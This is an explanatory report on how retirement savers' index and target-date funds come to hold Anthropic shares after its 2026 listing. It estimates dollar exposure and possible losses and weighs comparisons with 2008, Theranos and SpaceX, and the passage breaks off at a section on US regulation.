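Suppose the saver has $100,000 in a target-date fund meant for someone decades from retirement. A typical fund of this kind has about 90 per cent of its money in shares, three-fifths of them American, so the saver has about $54,000 in US stocks.

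According to a table in S&P's April consultation, a company with a float worth $1 trillion would have made up 1.558 per cent of the US total market index at March prices. The index including that company would therefore have been worth about $64.2 trillion, and everything else in it about $63.2 trillion. Anthropic's share of the index is its counted value divided by the sum of that value and the $63.2 trillion.

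At the closing price on 3 December, the 1.127 billion shares sold in the offering were worth $136 billion. Anthropic's weight was then 136 ÷ 63,300, or about 0.215 per cent, so about $116 of the saver's $54,000 was in Anthropic shares.

| Anthropic shares counted | Counted value | Weight | Saver's holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those sold in the offering | $136bn | 0.22% | $116 |
| All those free to sell after the 2026 results | $539bn | 0.85% | $456 |
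| Every share in the company | $1.58tn | 2.44% | $1,317 |

These figures are approximate because the index total dates from March. FTSE Russell (2026) put the Russell 3000, which covers nearly the whole US market, at $75.6 trillion at the end of April. Using that total would reduce each holding by about a sixth. The first row is in line with Vanguard's *A small step for SpaceX; not a giant leap for indexing* (2026), which reports that SpaceX shares made up 0.14 per cent of the total-market fund at the end of June, after the company's listing.

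The last row is an upper limit, because index providers will probably leave out the founders' shares, and perhaps those of Google and Amazon, for as long as those holders keep them. The middle row is more realistic for 2027. In that row, the saver's holding quadruples while the share price stays the same.

The funds' later purchases matter more to Klein and Glazer's case than the first one. As each part of the lock-up ends, index providers count more shares as float, and index funds must buy enough to match the new weight. If insiders are selling then, some of their shares go to retirement savers through the funds. If insiders keep their shares, the funds must buy from other shareholders, which tends to raise the price.

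Nasdaq updates the float every quarter and counts only shares that have already been released. S&P usually waits for a yearly review, but its committee may add a very large company's shares in stages so that the funds do not have to buy them all at once.

At first, a saver's choice of fund affects how much Anthropic stock they hold more than the detailed rules on float do. If the whole $100,000 were in an S&P 500 fund, the saver would hold no Anthropic shares. In a Nasdaq-100 fund, they would hold between $750 and $1,500 worth from 21 December. Few people are put in a Nasdaq-100 fund by default, so the savers with the most Anthropic stock at the start will mostly be those who chose a fund full of technology companies.

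### What a saver can change

In a typical 401(k), the saver can move out of the default fund online on any working day without paying tax on the move. The menu usually includes an S&P 500 fund, a bond fund and a cash-like option. The worker from January could therefore avoid Anthropic shares for at least a year by moving to the S&P 500 fund, but she would have to know that the two indexes have different rules. She would also have to choose her own bonds and foreign shares, which the target-date fund had provided.

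A saver cannot keep a total-market fund and remove one company from it. Some plans offer a brokerage account inside the 401(k) for choosing individual investments, but few people use it. She could stop contributing, but she would usually lose the money her employer adds. She also would not vote as a shareholder, because the fund manager votes the fund's shares. Anthropic's founders control most of the votes in any case.

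"No say" is therefore too strong as a description of the saver's rights, but it is closer to describing how people behave. Default funds work because most people leave them alone, and employers that enrol staff automatically rely on this. A saver who has never opened the fund's documents has agreed to own Anthropic only in the sense that she could have objected and didn't.

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) requires a saver's employer, and anyone else who runs the workplace plan, to act solely in savers' interest, invest with the care of a prudent expert and spread the risk. They must also keep checking the funds the plan offers and remove any that become imprudent. In Hughes v. Northwestern University (2022), the Supreme Court held that offering some good funds does not excuse an employer for keeping bad ones in the plan.

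Labor Department rules also shield an employer from liability for losses in a default fund if the fund is an approved type, such as a target-date fund, and the employer meets certain conditions. Savers must receive notice in advance and again each year, and must be able to move their money at least once a quarter.

These duties concern the fund as a whole. A court would be unlikely to find a total-market fund imprudent just because 0.2 per cent of it was in one expensive company. The employer may also have picked the fund years before Anthropic considered listing. Vanguard chose the index and Morningstar wrote its admission rules, but none of the three had to decide whether $83, or $121, was a fair price for the worker to pay.

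US law exempts publishers of general financial information from the rules for investment advisers, and index providers have relied on that exemption. In a letter to S&P in May, Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, argued that if S&P relaxed its rules to admit particular giant companies, it would be promoting their shares, and regulators should reconsider whether it was an adviser. Advisers owe their clients a duty of care, so reclassifying S&P could have given savers someone to hold responsible. S&P then kept its rules for the S&P 500, so much of the argument no longer applied to it. The argument could still apply to providers that did change their rules to admit very large IPOs, though they would reply that they changed a general rule and didn't recommend any company's shares.

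A traditional pension gives its members even less choice. The fund's trustees or managers pick the investments, and members usually cannot change them. But the employer has promised a set income, so if the fund loses money on Anthropic, the employer has to make up the shortfall. For a state or city pension, taxpayers may bear the cost. Members can still lose benefits if the employer fails, and federal insurance for private-sector pensions covers benefits only up to a limit. Klein and Glazer's premise requires that savers both lack a practical say and take the loss, as 401(k) savers do.

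### The case for owning everything

Vanguard says an index fund is supposed to own the new companies too. Rodney Comegys, chief investment officer of Vanguard Capital Management, says index funds originally offered investors a share in the growth of markets "without needing to outguess them". On this view, a fund that left out Anthropic would be betting that the shares were too expensive. Someone would have to make that judgement and decide when to reverse it, and savers would pay for the mistakes. A fund that stayed out between 25 November and 3 December would have missed a rise of more than 45 per cent.

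The reply is persuasive for a total-market fund that counts only tradable shares. Such a fund holds Anthropic in the same proportion as public investors overall, so its savers are no more exposed than the average public investor. The reply is less persuasive for the Nasdaq-100, where the triple weighting gives a new company with a small float a larger weight than its tradable shares alone would.

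An index fund can track the market without buying a new stock within a week of its listing. S&P makes companies wait a year before they can join the S&P 500, yet at the end of 2025 the index included all of the hundred largest US companies. Funds that track it remain among the most popular in the world. But the longer a fund waits, the less closely it follows the market it is meant to represent, and leaving out a company worth $1.58 trillion is a large omission.

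Vanguard's defence also addresses a slightly different complaint from Klein and Glazer's. It gives good reasons for a saver to let a set of rules make these decisions, but the worker who was enrolled in January never chose to do so. Several providers then rewrote their rules between March and June, while she was already contributing. Both Nasdaq and S&P invited public comments, so she could have responded if she had known that the outcome might affect her savings.

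## How much savers could lose

Klein and Glazer's third premise is that a failure could cost savers dearly. In early December, a typical default fund held about $116 of Anthropic shares for every $100,000 in a worker's account. Those shares could fall if Anthropic ran out of money, or if buyers had paid too much for them, even if the company did well. Investors could also lose confidence in AI as a whole and sell their shares in the big technology companies that savers have owned for years, which would cost a worker with $100,000 far more than $116.

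Anthropic's share price has swung widely since the listing. Within a week it fell as low as $73.85, 11 per cent below the offer price, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). By 3 December it had risen 64 per cent from that low, although Anthropic had published no new results in the meantime. On the afternoon of Friday 4 December, the latest price available as of 5 December, it was about $120, or 45 per cent above the offer price, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

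### Anthropic's finances

Anthropic added its third-quarter results to its registration statement on 2 November, the day the column appeared. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the figures below, except those for the first quarter, which are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
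|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7bn | –$1.7bn |
| April to June | $11.6bn | +$1.0bn |
| July to September | $17.0bn | –$0.6bn |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier, but quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. The company blamed that quarter's loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than power booked years ahead, and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

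The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but little of it was cash. Anthropic had raised money by selling notes that convert into shares. The value of the notes rose with the company's value, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes $80 billion of the loss to this revaluation and puts cash flow for the same six months at positive $3.9 billion, with $131 billion on hand. The offering and the private sale then brought in another $117.6 billion before fees, according to Anthropic. With roughly $250 billion and an operating loss of $0.6 billion a quarter, the company is not close to failing.

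The danger is how much Anthropic has promised to spend. Its purchase commitments and leases total $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing, and Rijo says they run over about two decades. That would average about $45 billion a year, though the payments probably won't be even. Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay a large part of these bills whether or not anyone uses the computers, while about 80 per cent of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use. Many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. It has been offering large customers discounts in return for fixed minimum payments over several years. In its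 registration statement, it warned that it might have to cut prices and wrote, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time".

Anthropic could therefore fail if demand stalled or a price war broke out while it still had to pay its computing bills, though that would probably take years. Even if the company had no revenue, $250 billion would cover more than five years of evenly spread computing payments, leaving aside wages and other costs. Some of its largest suppliers, including Google and Amazon, are also large shareholders, so they have a reason to renegotiate before pushing it into bankruptcy.

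### A good company at a bad price

The more likely way to lose money on Anthropic is by paying too much for its shares. At the 3 December price, the company's existing shares were worth about $1.58 trillion in total. If investors eventually value Anthropic at 25 times its yearly profit, a fairly ordinary multiple for a large American company, it would need about $63 billion a year in profit to be worth that much. If a quarter of its revenue were profit, it would need yearly revenue of about $250 billion, nearly four times the third-quarter pace.

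Anthropic would reach that level in less than a year if it kept growing at its latest rate of 47 per cent a quarter. At 10 per cent a quarter, which would still be fast for most companies, it would take three and a half years, and shareholders would have earned no return in that time.

Shareholders also have no guarantee that Anthropic will put profit first. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

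The best evidence on how buyers of new shares usually fare comes from Jay Ritter, the professor who commented on Anthropic's lock-up. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2025) covers 9,181 US companies that listed between 1980 and 2023. It assumes that an investor bought at the first day's closing price and held for three years, or until the shares left the exchange or 2024 ended, if either came sooner. It compares the investor's returns with those of an index of all US shares, weighted by company value.

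| Companies, by yearly sales before the IPO (2024 dollars) | Number | Average return | Gap to the market, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,181 | 19.4% | –20.2 |
| Under $100m | 5,168 | 5.8% | –33.7 |
| $100m or more | 4,013 | 36.9% | –2.8 |
| $100m or more, making a loss | 1,011 | 26.6% | –2.3 |
| $1bn or more | 835 | 32.2% | –1.8 |

Small companies account for most of the poor average. Companies with sales of at least $1 billion nearly kept up with the market, and they matched listed companies of similar size and price-to-book ratio. Among companies with sales above $100 million, those making a loss did about as well against the market as profitable ones. The five-year figures cover a smaller group of 3,404 IPOs from 1999 to 2021. Those shares were 17.5 percentage points behind the market after three years and 20.5 points behind after five, so most of the shortfall came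 in the first three years.

Ritter's averages count every company equally, but an index fund puts more money into bigger ones. Swedroe describes a study by the investment firm Dimensional of 6,362 IPOs from 1991 to 2018, weighted by company value and each held for its first year. The IPOs returned 6.9 per cent a year, against 9.1 per cent for the Russell 3000, and their returns varied almost twice as much. This result is less reassuring for Anthropic's buyers, because the largest companies influenced it most.

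A large company's size is also less reassuring when its shares are expensive. Ritter said in an August interview, Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026), that companies priced at more than ten times their yearly sales had done worse over the long run than cheaper ones. Those priced at more than 40 times sales trailed the market by 15.4 per cent over three years, while those below 40 beat it on average.

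Anthropic is close to that line. Its sales for the year to September were between $35 billion and $38 billion, assuming sales in the last quarter of 2025 fell between those of the quarters before and after it. At the first day's close, its existing shares were worth 34 to 38 times those sales, or 46 to 51 times counting shares it may have to issue later. The rise to $121 took the multiple above 40 even for existing shares alone. In May, Randewich put Nvidia, a highly profitable company, at 24 times sales. Anthropic's defenders can reasonably reply that the past year's sales are a poor guide to a business growing this fast. Based on the third-quarter pace of sales, the first-day multiple was about 19.

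Losses have also depended on when companies listed. AllMind's *IPO boom times are back* gives average three-year losses of 48 per cent for companies that listed in 1999 and 49 per cent for those that listed in 2021, both years when investors were unusually eager for new shares.

None of these samples includes a company like Anthropic. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that no company had ever gone public on a US exchange at more than $1 trillion. Earlier in the year, PitchBook's *Mega IPOs Could Threaten 2026 IPO Class* (2026) suggested that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic together could create more value than every venture-backed IPO since 2000. The largest past offerings are too few and too varied to give a useful average. The ten biggest, according to a comparison carried by KEYT, had raised a little over $180 billion between them. One was Visa, whose shares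 had returned 2,854 per cent from their 2008 offer price by May.

The finding about high prices probably applies to Anthropic, since it depends on investors expecting too much, which they can do with a company of any size, but the finding about small companies with hardly any sales probably does not. Anthropic's size also makes an enormous gain less likely. A few winners like Google, which has grown more than 140-fold since its first trading day in 2004, lift the average return on IPOs. If Anthropic's existing shares grew as much, they would be worth over $180 trillion, more than twice the value of the whole US share market in April.

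The worker would find an ordinary shortfall hard to notice. If her $116 of Anthropic shares trailed the market by 15.4 per cent over three years, she would be about $18 worse off.

### Index buying and the end of lock-ups

When a company joins the S&P 500, funds that track the index must buy its shares, which can push up the price. In *The Disappearing Index Effect*, Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon found that the average jump shrank from about 7 per cent in the 1990s to under 1 per cent in the 2010s. Traders had learned to supply the shares, and many new members were moving up from an index of smaller companies, whose funds sold as the S&P 500 funds bought.

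Anthropic has no such sellers, and only a small fraction of its shares is available to trade, so the effect could be larger. But a 7 per cent overpayment on $116 is about $8.

By contrast, share prices tend to fall when lock-ups end. In a study of 1,948 lock-ups that ended between 1988 and 1997, Laura Field and Gordon Hanka found an average fall of about 1.5 per cent over the three days around the end date. Most of those companies released all the locked-up shares at once on a publicly known date, whereas Anthropic's are released in batches over a year.

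The insider shares due to be unlocked on 15 December are worth up to $37 billion at the 3 December price, several times what the Nasdaq-100 funds are expected to buy six days later. Those funds could buy all the shares insiders sell only if most insiders kept theirs. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, also expected insider sales and lock-up dates to help determine whether the price would hold.

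If the price fell at the end of a lock-up, the shares default savers already held would lose value, but their funds would pay less for the additional shares they will have to buy as the float grows. Someone who bought $10,000 of Anthropic shares at $121 and isn't planning to buy more would take the loss without that benefit.

### The AI shares savers already owned

Long before Anthropic listed, the worker's fund had put a large part of her money into companies whose value depends on AI. At the end of 2025, Nvidia made up nearly 8 per cent of the S&P 500, Microsoft about 6 per cent, Alphabet (Google's parent) between 5 and 6 per cent, and Amazon just under 4 per cent. Their weights were slightly lower in a total-market index, where together they made up about a fifth. About $11,000 of the worker's $54,000 in US shares was therefore in those four companies, nearly a hundred times what she later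 had in Anthropic. The weights have changed since, but in Ritter's August interview, Alphabet and Nvidia were each valued at more than $4 trillion.

She also owned part of Anthropic through her Alphabet and Amazon shares. At the 3 December price, Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic were worth about $485 billion, and her portion was worth about $370. That is three times her direct holding, and she would have had most of it even if Anthropic had never gone public.

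On 4 December, the S&P 500 fell 1.47 per cent and its technology sector more than 3.8 per cent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia lost 7.81 per cent. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) notes that more of the index's shares rose than fell, so a few very large companies must have outweighed the rest. If the total market fell as far as the S&P 500, the worker lost about $790 on her US shares that day. That was nearly seven times the value of her direct stake in Anthropic, whose shares barely moved.

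Part of the cause was OpenAI, whose shares are not listed on an exchange. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, and investors sold shares in its suppliers. Shares in the cloud company CoreWeave fell 12 per cent. Nvidia also had problems of its own, including a Senate hearing on its chips reaching China and a report that it would miss a filing deadline.

Stocks had also fallen in November. *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink* (Venema, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones average joined the Nasdaq in a correction on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's debut. A correction usually means a fall of at least 10 per cent from a recent high. A week later, Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were on course for their worst November since 2008.

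### Whether AI shares cost too much

Sceptics can point first to OpenAI. At the end of November, its recent sales projected over a year came to about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 per cent below its target. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts the company's latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion. Forlini cites a forecast that OpenAI will use up $45 billion of cash this year, and reports that it has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its asking price.

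Anthropic is in better shape, but investors had doubts about its growth too. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* that, before the IPO, some who attended a private meeting with the company thought it would have to limit its valuation target. Since then, Google and Amazon have released well-received new models, which give customers more alternatives and make it harder for Anthropic to raise prices.

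The optimists' main evidence is that customers are paying. In Fortune (2026), Witheiler, who manages private-company investments at the firm Wellington, contrasts AI companies with dotcom businesses that had audiences but no sales. Anthropic's figures support this. Its existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year before, and about 250 of them each spent more than $10 million over the year. OpenAI told Forlini that its revenue from businesses, on an annual basis, had doubled in the third quarter. A source familiar with OpenAI's finances said the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet.

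Both sides can find support in Anthropic's spending. In the first half of 2026, computing to serve customers took about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue, while computing for research took about 60 cents. Optimists see a very profitable service and a company that is choosing to invest in research. Sceptics doubt that it has a choice, because customers will leave if a rival offers a better model. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as a plan to have AI speed up AI research, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed. If so, the research spending is a running cost, and the profit investors are waiting for could be delayed repeatedly.

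The optimists' best evidence is AI sales, which show that the technology is useful and weaken the argument that it will fail. But the companies selling it may still not earn enough to justify their share prices, so this evidence counters only part of Klein and Glazer's premise.

### Losses on a $100,000 account

The estimates below use the same $100,000 target-date fund, with $54,000 in US shares, $36,000 in foreign shares and $10,000 in bonds. They assume that a third of the US shares are AI-related, including the four giants, other chip makers and cloud companies, and Anthropic. They also assume that a tenth of the foreign shares are AI-related, mainly Asian chip makers. A narrower definition would give smaller losses. The 2027 column assumes that the index counts every share that is free to sell after Anthropic's annual results.

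| Event | Loss with the December 2026 holding | Loss with the possible 2027 holding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic falls by 50% | $58 | $228 |
| Anthropic becomes worthless | $116 | $456 |
| All AI-related shares fall by 30% | About $6,500 | About $6,500 |
| AI-related shares fall by 30% and all others by 10% | About $13,300 | About $13,300 |

The first two rows leave out the worker's indirect stake. If Anthropic became worthless, she could lose about $370 more through Alphabet and Amazon. Such a collapse would almost certainly bring down other AI shares too, so it belongs with the lower rows as much as the upper ones.

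A general fall in AI shares is by far the largest risk to her savings. A 30 per cent fall would cost her more than fifty times as much as losing her entire direct Anthropic holding. It is also easier to imagine, since share prices can drop that far without any company failing.

The IPO adds very little to that loss. In the third row, Anthropic's shares account for about $35 of the $6,500 in December and $137 in 2027. But the fund bought those shares by selling a little of everything else, and about a third of what it sold was already invested in AI companies. The extra loss is therefore about $23 in December and $91 in 2027.

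If the index eventually included every Anthropic share, the worker's direct holding would reach about $1,317 at the 3 December price. OpenAI could add a similar amount if it listed at a similar size. Together, the two holdings would be less than 3 per cent of her account, a loss that most people decades from retirement could bear.

If all the $10 trillion in 401(k)s were invested like hers, Anthropic becoming worthless would cost savers about $12 billion altogether. That is an overestimate, because many accounts hold S&P 500 funds or fewer shares. On the same basis, a 30 per cent fall in AI shares would cost them about $650 billion.

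A saver with the whole $100,000 in a Nasdaq-100 fund could lose about $15,000 if AI-related shares made up half the index and fell 30 per cent. A target-date fund for people retiring now typically keeps about half its money in shares, so the same fall would reduce a $100,000 account by about $3,600. That is less than the younger worker would lose, but a retiree who is already drawing on the account may have to sell before prices recover.

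## The comparisons with 2008, Theranos and SpaceX

Klein and Glazer cited the 2008 crisis, Theranos and SpaceX. Shares fell by more than 30 per cent in 2008, and a 30 per cent fall in AI shares would cost the worker from January about $6,500. EconoTimes names the three cases but doesn't explain how the column argued from them, so the purposes given below are inferences.

### How mortgage losses reached savers in 2008

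Klein and Glazer probably cited 2008 to show that a gamble can harm people who took no part in it. Before the crisis, American lenders made millions of home loans to people who could keep up the payments only by refinancing, which depended on rising house prices. Banks bundled the loans into bonds and sold them around the world. They also used borrowed money to hold many of the bonds themselves. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had about $31 of assets for every $1 of its shareholders' money, so a fall of just over 3 per cent in the value of its assets would have wiped its shareholders out.

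Much of the borrowing had to be renewed every few days or weeks. When house prices fell, lenders couldn't tell which banks held the bad loans, and they stopped renewing. The banks had to sell assets quickly, which lowered the price of similar assets at every other bank. Lehman failed on 15 September 2008. A day later the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had promised to cover other firms' mortgage losses. Lenders then cut credit to ordinary businesses, which laid off staff, and US unemployment reached 10 per cent in October 2009.

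The S&P 500 fell 57 per cent between October 2007 and March 2009. According to the Investment Company Institute, the total held in 401(k)s fell from about $3.0 trillion to $2.2 trillion during 2008 and passed its old level by the end of 2010. New contributions account for part of that recovery. Someone who put a lump sum into an S&P 500 fund at the peak and added nothing would have waited until about spring 2012 to get the money back, counting dividends. The index, which excludes dividends, did not regain its old level until March 2013.

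In 2008, US shares lost 37 per cent and foreign shares about 45 per cent, while bonds gained about 5 per cent. The same returns would cost the worker about $36,000 of her $100,000. At her age she could probably recover, because she would keep buying shares while they were cheap. People close to retirement had less time to recover. Target-date funds for those retiring in 2010 lost nearly a quarter of their value on average that year, and the worst lost about 41 per cent. Workers who lost their jobs and cashed in their savings sold near the bottom.

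The crisis is therefore good evidence that savers can be hurt by risks they never chose. But it does little to support blocking an IPO, because savers lost money on shares they had owned for years rather than on new listings. The worker would lose money the same way if Nvidia and Microsoft fell.

### Debt and circular financing

The dotcom crash initially destroyed more wealth than bad mortgages did in the 2008 crisis, but it caused less damage. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. American shareholders lost several times the value of all the subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit) outstanding in 2007. Yet few banks failed, and the recession of 2001 was mild.

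The main difference from 2008 was debt. Lenders can bankrupt a company that can't repay them, but shareholders can only sell their shares to someone else. The $117.6 billion that Anthropic raised by selling new shares in November is therefore less likely to set off a similar crisis than the same sum in loans would be. The International Bar Association compares today's spending on AI infrastructure with the building of the internet in the late 1990s and early 2000s, which is probably a closer match.

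Astra Taylor, who warned of another 2008 on Democracy Now!, described data centre construction as redundant and its "circular" debt financing as "a waste of resources that also endangers the public". Many of the circular deals involve shares rather than debt, so her description combines two risks.

In November 2025, for example, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips, so some of their investment would come back to the two suppliers as sales.

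Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a customer, which spends it all on chips that cost $4 billion to make. Ignoring tax, the chip maker reports a $6 billion profit, although the only money it received was its own. If investors expect that profit every year and value the chip maker at 25 times its annual profit, the sales add $150 billion to its value. If the customer then fails, the chip maker loses its $10 billion stake and the sales, and its shares could lose the whole $150 billion. A saver who owned the chip maker through an index fund would bear part of that loss even if the customer had never gone public.

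Something similar happened to Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment whose shares were among the most widely held in America. In the late 1990s it lent young telecoms companies money to buy its products. Many of these companies went bankrupt, and Lucent's shares fell from about $84 at the end of 1999 to less than $1 in 2002.

Such deals are less worrying when the customer has paying customers of its own. Many of the companies that borrowed from Lucent had few. Anthropic has many, so a supplier that invests in it is funding the growth of a service people already buy, though it may be funding too much growth. OpenAI is a more doubtful case because its revenue has stopped growing while its computing bills continue to rise.

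Debt is also a growing part of the boom. In 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that the world would spend about $2.9 trillion on data centres by 2028, and that the large technology companies could cover only about half from their cash flow. Much of the rest would be borrowed. The cloud company CoreWeave has borrowed billions of dollars against the Nvidia chips it rents out. Chips are weaker collateral than the houses behind mortgages because they can become outdated within a few years, while a bank can usually sell a repossessed house for a good part of the loan.

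Bond funds, insurers and private lending funds hold much of this debt. Most of them can keep their investors' money for longer than Lehman could keep its lenders', so they are less exposed to a sudden run. The big banks also have more shareholders' money to absorb losses than they did then. But banks lend to the private funds, which publish little about their loans, so outsiders would again struggle to tell who was in trouble. Taylor's warning of a crash in share prices is credible, but whether a crash would bring down banks, as in 2008, depends on these poorly disclosed debts.

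A ban on listings would not reduce those debts. OpenAI would still have to pay for its data centres, and if it couldn't sell shares to the public, it might borrow more.

### Theranos

Theranos was a celebrated company whose product did not work. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003 and claimed that it could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Its own machine could do only about a dozen, and the company ran most of its tests on other companies' equipment. John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* exposed this in October 2015. Theranos closed in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

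Theranos never went public, but it raised more than $900 million privately, at a valuation that reached $9 billion. The Walton family, heirs to the Walmart fortune, invested about $150 million, Rupert Murdoch $125 million, and the DeVos and Cox families $100 million each. Those four accounted for about half the total and lost nearly all they invested. A judge later ordered Holmes and the company's former president, Ramesh Balwani, to repay investors $452 million, far more than either is likely to have.

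Because Theranos stayed private, ordinary savers avoided most of the loss, but not all of it. The pharmacy chain Walgreens sued Theranos to recover $140 million, and the supermarket chain Safeway spent about $350 million on clinics for Theranos tests. Both chains were listed companies when they made their deals, so index funds bore a small part of the cost. Index funds also hold part of Anthropic indirectly, through Google and Amazon.

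A listing would not have cost those funds much more. At its peak, Theranos was worth less than 0.04 per cent of the US share market, so someone with $54,000 in US shares would have owned about $20 of it, even if the index had counted every share. People who bought the stock themselves would have suffered the serious losses. Patients were harmed even without a listing, since Theranos had to void two years of results from its machines.

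Staying private also helped the deception last. According to the SEC's 2018 complaint, Theranos told investors that it would take in more than $100 million in 2014, when its actual revenue was a little over $100,000. A registration statement must include audited accounts, which would have made a gap that large very hard to hide. Because Theranos was not listed, nobody could sell its shares short either. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less, so they have a reason to look for fraud and publicise it.

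However, public filings don't prevent fraud. The energy company Enron filed audited accounts for years while hiding its debts, and went bankrupt in December 2001. About 60 per cent of the money in its employees' 401(k) plan was in Enron's own shares, and the employees lost more than $1 billion. Still, studying Enron's accounts led both the short seller Jim Chanos and the *Fortune* reporter Bethany McLean to raise doubts about the company months before it collapsed.

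Keeping a fraudulent company private thus limits who can lose money on it, while listing it makes the fraud easier to find. Klein and Glazer can fairly use Theranos to support the first point, but its resemblance to Anthropic or OpenAI is weak. A patient can't tell an accurate blood test from a wrong one, but a business that pays for an AI system to write software can see whether the software works, and customers have kept paying. An AI company could more easily mislead investors about its costs or future orders than about whether its product works. Scherer's complaint that nobody had audited Anthropic's 2026 results is closer to the lesson of Theranos than any doubt about the product, and an audit would address it.

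### SpaceX since June

SpaceX is the only one of the three cases that involved a large IPO. Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company sold its shares at $135 and began trading on Nasdaq on 12 June. The IPO raised about $75 billion, then a record, according to CBS News' *SpaceX shares soar following record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). HNGN's *SpaceX rose 19% in its Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the first day's closing price valued the company at about $2.1 trillion. The listing made Musk the world's first trillionaire, so Klein and Glazer could cite it as a recent case of an IPO enriching a founder.

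The later prices below come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026) and a Chinese market report, 金融界's *美股异动* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, first trade | $150.00 | +11% |
| 12 June, close | $161.11 | +19% |
| 28 October | $145.23 | +8% |
| 27 November | $127.44 | –6% |
| 4 December, early trading | $131.29 | –3% |

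When the column appeared, investors who had bought at the offer price had probably made a small gain. By early December they had a small loss, while those who bought at the first day's close were down 18.5 per cent. Much of the fall came in November, when the wider market also fell. 钛媒体's *美股收评*, another Chinese report, says the S&P 500 lost 3.11 per cent that month, the Nasdaq Composite 3.77 per cent and an index of chip makers 11.7 per cent. SpaceX's fall of about 12 per cent was similar to that of the chip makers supplying the AI boom.

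SpaceX also has a direct stake in that boom. According to the International Bar Association, Anthropic has committed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. That is $15 billion a year, or more than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. If Anthropic couldn't pay, savers would lose on their SpaceX shares as well.

On the eve of SpaceX's IPO, the newsletter writer zeithistoriker complained in *SpaceX cometh (bundled with World Baby and Sanctions)* that Nasdaq had changed its rules to rush the shares into people's pension funds. The writer argued that SpaceX earned far too little to justify its price and depended on untested ideas such as data centres in space, and that the listing would make Musk "even more of a load-bearing pillar of the financial economy".

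The effect on default funds has been small so far. At its June weight in Vanguard's total-market fund, SpaceX made up about $76 of the worker's $54,000 in US shares. If the fund paid the first-day closing price, by 4 December she had lost about $14 on SpaceX and the fund had lost about $600 million, less than 0.03 per cent of its value. Vanguard would normally have bought a few days later, so its price may have been higher or lower.

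A saver with $100,000 in a Nasdaq-100 fund probably had closer to $1,500 in SpaceX, because SpaceX has a heavier weighting in that index. On the same assumption about price, that saver had lost about $270.

Insiders have lost far more on paper. Between the first day's close and 4 December, the company's value fell by about $390 billion. The shares sold in the offering, roughly 4 per cent of the total, accounted for about $17 billion of that. Musk and the other early owners still held shares worth far more than they had paid.

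The SpaceX listing therefore supports the claim that index funds buy new shares without asking savers, but not yet the claim that savers lose a lot of money as a result. Six months is a short test, since the shortfall on new shares in Ritter's figures built up over about three years. A share price close to $135 also doesn't prove that $135 was reasonable.

A merger with Tesla, Musk's electric-car company, could also soon bring SpaceX to savers whose funds have so far left it out. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, confirmed on 3 December that she was leading a committee to consider the merger. 金融界 reports that the companies had not reached an agreement and that Denholm could not guarantee one. Days earlier, 钛媒体 had described them as close to a deal that might be completed by early 2027.

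Tesla is in the S&P 500, and if it merged with SpaceX, the combined company would probably keep Tesla's place. SpaceX by itself can't join before June 2027, and then only if it passes the profit test. A merger could bring SpaceX into the index sooner, so a worker who had moved to an S&P 500 fund to avoid newly listed companies might end up owning it anyway.

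## Whether the United States can stop a company from going public

No American regulator can refuse a share sale just because the shares look like a bad investment. The SEC can hold up a sale if the company's disclosure is false or incomplete, and Congress could pass a law that went further. Klein and Glazer's fourth premise, that the law can block the listings, is therefore true mainly of Congress.

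### From filing to sale

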